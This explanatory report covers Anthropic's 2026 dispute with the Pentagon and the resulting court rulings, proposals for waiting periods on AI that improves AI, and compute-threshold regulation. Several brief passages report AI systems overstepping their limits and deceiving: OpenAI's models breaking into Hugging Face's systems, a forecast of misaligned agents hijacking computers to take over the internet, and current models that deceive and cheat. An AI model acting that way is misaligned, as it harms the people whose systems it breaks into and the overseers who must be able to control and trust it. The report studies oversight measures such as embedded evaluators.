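### Anthropic's two restrictions

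Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

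These restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after handing it over, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly because it considered Claude too unreliable for a use where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it mainly argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

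The restriction on weapons could in principle end once the models became reliable enough. The restriction on surveillance depends more on a view about what the law should be, which a better model would not change.

In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

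Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on March 3. A day later his under secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

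### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

The statute before Lin, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27 Lin ruled that this means covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and does not include openly insisting on a contract term. She also found serious procedural failures. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, which Hegseth had a duty to consider.

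Lin also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had complained in his memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and there was no sign that the Pentagon had considered Anthropic a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. She struck down the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

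The memorandum is direct evidence that public criticism mattered. Lin also inferred from a government filing that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. This is harder to believe, because three days before the punishment Hegseth had offered to spare the company if it accepted them.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on an AI news site. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's use of the statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a company with good intentions could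 still meet it.

Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean deliberate and deceptive subversion because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the trade association CCIA, similarly warns that the majority has turned a protection against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers. CCIA is not neutral, since it filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its members would be subject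 to the precedent.

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon cannot forbid its contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

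On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. That prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

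### What refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the government's measures stood, it expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

If that means at least $2 billion, the agreement itself accounted for no more than 5% of the feared loss. The rest would have come from contractors, other agencies and nervous customers. Refusing the Pentagon's term became expensive mainly because the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from other business.

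The government's measures did some damage to Anthropic. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. But on March 26 Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. The administration then removed the labels covered by her order and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force because the appeals court refused in April to suspend it.

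Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. The claim is hard to verify, and the figure Anthropic gave Lin was a forecast that assumed every measure took effect. The clearest loss is the Pentagon's own business, worth up to about $100 million a year under the agreement. Contractors' defence work adds an unknown amount, which could be much larger.

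Anthropic also benefited in some ways. It kept its restrictions and won a ruling that the government had broken the law. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, and Anthropic's consumer app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart in the days after the refusal. The government argued in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, though the AI industry's growth could explain much of the increase. Some agencies still wanted its products, and news reports in April described the National Security Agency and NASA deploying its new model, Mythos.

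### Whether the three limits held

Anthropic's two restrictions held in the sense that the company did not change their wording, even when keeping it was costly. Of the three companies, only Anthropic is known to have kept a military limit under a direct threat from a government. However, it had already given up most of its other restrictions in the negotiations, so only a small part of the original list survived.

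It is not known whether the Pentagon kept to the written limits. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and no outside inspector could check, so a breach might never have become public.

Anthropic kept its military restrictions in the same week that it gave up its pledge to pause training. One likely reason is that a pause would have stopped the company's main work for an unknown period, while refusing the Pentagon put a limited share of its revenue at risk, even on its own worst forecast. The military restrictions were also easier to defend in public than a pause based on ambiguous tests, because they named two uses that many people already feared.

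Google's pledge and OpenAI's ban did not hold. Both companies deleted them without facing an ultimatum. A company that wants to enter a market can quietly remove a limit in advance, and outsiders may then never find out whether it would have kept the limit when faced with a real offer.

### What rivals agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI said it had the same two red lines, plus a third against automated high-stakes decisions, such as social credit scoring, but the contract terms it published are weaker than this suggests.

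| | Anthropic's restrictions | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Anthropic's usage policy applies | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance in the US | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, consistent with applicable law |
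| Means of enforcement | Contract only | Contract, plus OpenAI's own safety systems, cloud-only access and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

The condition on autonomous weapons matters most. Directive 3000.09 does not always require a person to approve each attack, so OpenAI's term may permit weapons that Anthropic's would prohibit. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the terms. The contract cites the 2023 directive by date, but only in a sentence about testing. The main restriction refers to what "Department policy" requires, without giving a date.

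OpenAI's term on surveillance is closer to Anthropic's. The company added it within days, after critics pointed out that the first version mostly restated existing law. What it prohibits still depends on the word "intentional" and on how government lawyers interpret surveillance when an agency analyses data about Americans that it bought from companies.

OpenAI's models run in the cloud with its own safety systems, so the company may be able to detect or block a prohibited use, which Anthropic could not do. Amodei dismissed these systems as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum. He was criticising a competitor that had just replaced his company, and the public cannot inspect how the systems work on classified networks. OpenAI's arrangement may prove stronger in practice than its written terms suggest, but only if its staff are willing to stop a use that the Pentagon considers lawful.

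Other companies accepted similar terms. News reports in February said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. In April The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. It reportedly said that Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. If so, Google cannot enforce these limits, which are also weaker than the public pledge against weapons it made eight years earlier.

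### Who should limit a government customer

The government argues that elected authorities should decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Constitution, statutes and the laws of war already restrict what the Pentagon may do. On this view, a supplier that adds its own restrictions is making national policy without a mandate, even if its intentions are good. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions.

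There is also a practical argument that an officer might have to wait for a company's permission in an emergency. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. The appeals court's majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause important operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also stressed at the hearing in May how unpredictable such models are. The Pentagon cannot easily tell whether a new version reflects its maker's views about war.

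This concern grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. News reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. But Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

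Anthropic's defenders reply that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026) also argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. On this view, the government may refuse Anthropic's terms but may not punish the company for offering them.

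"All lawful uses" also gives officials more power than the argument about elected authorities implies. Congress has not written detailed rules for AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, so much depends on policies the Pentagon can change and on how its lawyers read older statutes. Anthropic objected for this reason, arguing that the law had not caught up with AI.

Anthropic's claim to special knowledge supports its restriction on autonomous weapons more than its restriction on surveillance. Anthropic knows a great deal about how Claude fails, so its warning that the model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons deserves attention. But the Pentagon also tests each new model and could eventually show that the warning was out of date. Anthropic has less of an advantage on surveillance, because how much the state should know about its citizens is mainly a political question. The government's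 democratic argument is strongest on surveillance, but that is also where a check outside the executive is most needed.

A company's power to limit military use of AI depends largely on how many other suppliers there are. If only one company could provide a capability that the armed forces needed, its refusal would come close to a veto. Hegseth said he had plenty of alternatives, which weakens his claim that Anthropic was seizing control of military decisions. If he did, Anthropic's restrictions could keep Claude out of certain uses without stopping the Pentagon from pursuing them with another model.

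Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If her reading of the ruling is right, other suppliers will find it harder to refuse as Anthropic did. A limit that covered every model the Pentagon might buy would probably have to come from Congress. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves, but neither requirement forbids any use.

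## Proposed waiting periods for AI that improves AI

A waiting period would require a developer to wait a set number of days before using a newly trained model to help build the next one. It is a growth limit because it slows improvement, although it doesn't cap how capable models may become. So far it exists as a proposal for a US law and as one company's experiment. Dario Amodei set out both in November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training.

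### Why the rate of growth matters

Developers have used AI to help build AI for years. Amodei describes a spectrum of such uses in a passage reproduced by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. At one end, models do routine work such as speeding up the arithmetic on a company's chips or writing code to filter training data. At the other end, a future model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI may soon be capable of it and that no company should attempt it.

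The worry is that a better model speeds up research, which produces an even better model sooner. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. The following generations would take 120, 80, 53 and 36 days, so five new models would arrive in about 470 days instead of 900. The numbers are invented, but they show why speed alone can be dangerous. A two-month safety test would fit into the first three gaps but not the last two, so the last two models would each be finished before testing of the previous one was complete.

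Nobody knows how far this would go. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* offers a guess that better software, such as improved training algorithms and data, has driven about half of recent AI progress, and computing power the rest. If AI could do all the research, software might improve roughly ten times as fast. Several bottlenecks could prevent this, though the presentation treats none as decisive: new ideas may become harder to find, experiments need a lot of computing power, and developers must train each new model from scratch.

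Some acceleration has already begun. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dated the change across the industry to roughly the summer of 2026.

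Amodei's other reason for wanting to slow down was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is only one executive's forecast, but it carries some weight because he was warning about his own industry's products.

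Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study such behaviour directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

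### What Amodei wants governments to require

The September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

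Amodei considers the embedded evaluators essential because nobody could verify a promise to slow down without them. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and would report incidents. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei reported in November that they had started work.

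The November essay turned these ideas into principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The law would also require embedded evaluators.

Two of the principles would limit growth directly. One is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

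Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The government could stop a company from selling a model or using it internally, but only through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

This is close to the promise Anthropic abandoned in February, except that a government would enforce it against every company. Enforcement would address Anthropic's worry about rivals, but not the problem of ambiguous test results. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, given the state of the science. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies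 use for AI research.

### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier, when training has finished, and which research the rule covers.

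The company also delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, contains Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment.

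No written rule fixed in advance what would start or end the delay, so it is a decision rather than a formal limit. It does show that Anthropic will give up some time without an accident forcing it to. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind, but the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for many reasons.

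| Measure | What it restricts | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic now, all frontier companies under the proposed law) | Hiding unsafe practices and incidents | Training and releasing models at any speed |
| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | Using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | Capability research with older models, and safety research with the new one |
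| Proposed blocks at capability thresholds | Training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards | Any speed of progress, if safeguards keep up |
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | The same use as the longer wait, but only at Anthropic | The same research, and ending the trial at any time |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Pretraining one model | Other research, work on existing models, and sales |

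### How much time a wait buys

How much a wait delays research depends on how much the new model would have sped it up. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the older model does. During a wait of *W* days, researchers developing the next model with the older one finish work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new one. The wait therefore delays the next model by *W* − *W*/*s* days, or *W*(1 − 1/*s*), provided they would not finish that model before the wait ends.

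| Length of wait | New model makes research 1.3 times as fast | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days lost | 7 days lost | 11 days lost |
| 60 days | 14 days lost | 30 days lost | 48 days lost |
| 90 days | 21 days lost | 45 days lost | 72 days lost |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that the new model would speed up all the work equally, but some of it, such as a long training run, is limited by the speed of the chips. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in a year can't be used as *s*, because it compares two years rather than two successive models.

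The formula suggests that a wait would slow a developer little while AI contributes little to research, and most once AI does nearly all of it. Developers would therefore find a wait easy to adopt early on, but would be most tempted to drop it when it was having the most effect. Anthropic has not yet reached that point. Its 14-day wait is only an experiment, so the company could end it without breaking a promise.

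A fixed wait can also become too short. In the earlier example, where each model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays each of the second, third and fourth new models by 20 days. But the developer could finish the fifth with an older model in 53 days, before the wait ended. This is a good reason to let an agency lengthen the period, as Amodei suggests.

The AI Futures Project has made more elaborate estimates with its own model of AI progress. It looked at two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

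| Measure | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this assumption generous and stresses that the results are very uncertain. If a law covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, as Amodei's wording suggests, a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Even on the generous assumption, the wait provides less than half a year, while Amodei hoped for a year or two. To reach that, the agency would have to lengthen the wait a great deal, or other measures would have to make up the difference.

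For Anthropic's six-week delay, the same modelling gives a median postponement of dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small largely because the delay holds up a training run while research and development continue. Staff can keep testing better methods on smaller models and use what they learn when the run starts in January. The resulting model may therefore be better than one trained in November and make up much of the lost time. A 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic repeated it for every new model, because each wait would interrupt the use of AI to improve AI.

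However, the 2 to 3 days measure only the slowdown. Anthropic mainly wanted the time to improve its security and alignment before it had a more powerful model to protect. If it makes those improvements, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

### The White House accord and other joint promises

Amodei's second step depends on other companies. Several leading developers also called for slower development in September, and many of them attended a White House meeting with President Trump on the 29th, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Five AI developers (Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI) and the chip company Nvidia signed the resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *AISN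 #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

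Duball calls the pact the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has the same six signatories and the same four points, so this is probably another name for the accord.

Amodei regards the accord as a step towards embedded evaluators. But it contains no waiting period and no threshold at which anyone must stop, so the signatories could comply with it and still build models faster every month. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

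The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but said it left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies.

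Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI has also come out in favour of pacing. In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles commit developers to a "human-centred approach". This is a principle in Schuett and colleagues' sense, and almost any developer could claim to follow it.

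### The bills in Congress

Only a law could impose the longer wait on every American developer. At the time of the accord, Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report.

By early December, members of Congress had nevertheless made three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

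The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the proposal most relevant to growth because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities increase. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

An agency with the power to limit capability growth would still have to decide how to measure capability and how much growth to allow. Until it did, developers would have no formal limit to follow. The agency would probably face heavy lobbying over both decisions. A waiting period is easier to write because it is measured in days, although the agency would still have to define which models it covers.

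Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. In September 2026, Amodei was already worried about the next 6 to 12 months. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

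Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks companies that comply with such a law should still be open to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. These positions make it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to accept weak federal rules in return for protection from stronger ones.

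### Whether the waits are long enough

Häggström says the 14-day wait is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that Anthropic could no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress stops during each wait. The waits would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. In practice, research would continue with older models, so the delay would be shorter. By the formula above, it would be about 67 days if each new model made research five times as fast, and about 19 days if each made it 1.3 times as fast.

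Häggström objects even more to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do too. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so, and that Anthropic could abandon the project.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with hypothetical odds. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does, then Anthropic stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. The argument depends on Anthropic being much more careful than its rivals. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it is, and its staff may be biased towards believing so.

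The gap between companies helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a company that alone kept a 60-day wait would lose 30 days per generation. After three generations it would be three months behind, about the whole gap between the leading American companies. With a 14-day wait, it would be three weeks behind. The longer wait is therefore much easier to adopt if every company must keep it, as Gan's model of racing labs would also suggest.

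Lifland thinks all these periods are too short. He believes nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, so making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. But he considers the 14-day trial worthwhile, partly because it would give a company practice at this kind of pacing.

### Whether anyone could check

Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the six-week delay is real. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some new models, in which case it might have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Readers can't tell from the announcement alone. Jacob Young replies that Amodei made the claim so publicly that somebody inside the company would probably expose a sham. That offers some protection, but embedded evaluators with access to training schedules would offer more.

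When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, it said there would have to be a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed down, Scientific American reported. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run is evidence against his view, though not very strong evidence if the delay set progress back by only a few days.

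A waiting period should be easier to verify than a general promise to slow down, because it covers particular models on particular dates, and a company's computers can record which teams used those models. Evaluators would find it harder to decide what counts as capability research. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably might improve its safety and also make it better at designing its successor. Researchers could also save their most promising experiments until the wait ends, which would comply with the rule but reduce its effect.

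### Competition law and China

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement among AI companies to delay better models could look like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible answer to racing, but a competition authority might worry that customers would wait longer for better models while the companies kept their market positions.

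A legal requirement would largely avoid the problem because the government would impose the wait, so companies would not need to agree on one. A company that waits alone, as Anthropic does with its 14-day trial, also makes no agreement. A wait on the most advanced models might even help smaller competitors, which could keep using their weaker models without delay while they caught up. But the law would hurt these competitors if it also required them to accept audits and embedded evaluators.

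The objection about China is harder to answer. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that, for the later milestone, a 60 to 90 day wait would delay American companies by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, that delay would use up more than half of a six-month lead, or between a quarter and a half of a twelve-month one.

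Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient in frontier AI. Amodei supports strict export controls to protect that lead and, according to Mowshowitz, asks Congress to pass the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

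Lifland agrees that the American lead matters, but he thinks no plausible lead is long enough if safety requires many years of slower progress, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

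Lifland's plan would use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree to a deal, while Amodei's would keep more of the lead but might leave too little time for safety research. Better security would help with either plan. If China could steal the weights of the best American model, it could catch up at once, no matter how fast American companies were moving. If Anthropic uses its six-week delay to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may protect the American lead more than it reduces it.

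## Limits measured in computing power

Most attempts to set a formal limit on AI growth have relied on training compute. Governments use it to decide which developers must report to them, and some researchers want to use it to forbid the largest models. Either kind of rule can become ineffective even if everyone obeys it, because developers keep learning to build more capable models with less compute.

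### Why regulators chose training compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations. Nobody can predict the finished model's abilities as precisely, so a rule based on ability usually can't be applied until the model exists.

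Training on this scale is also expensive. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 29,000 would cost around $900 million to buy. Few companies can afford that, so the rule does not affect universities or most start-ups, and regulators have only a few developers to watch.

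The main objection is that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised it in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that used a threshold of 10^26 operations. He warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that uses the same threshold.

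### Numbers that trigger duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, before this requirement made a difference. He could revoke it without Congress because it was an executive order and not a law.

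The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also treat a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it considers the model equally capable. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

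California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. They reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, groups them with a similar law in Illinois and describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

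None of these rules forbids training a larger model. They also leave developers to calculate how much computing power they have used, so a regulator would usually learn from the developer that a model had exceeded the threshold. This is tolerable for a reporting duty, since a company gains little by hiding a model it is about to sell, but it would be a serious weakness in a ban.

### Proposals to forbid larger models

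Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

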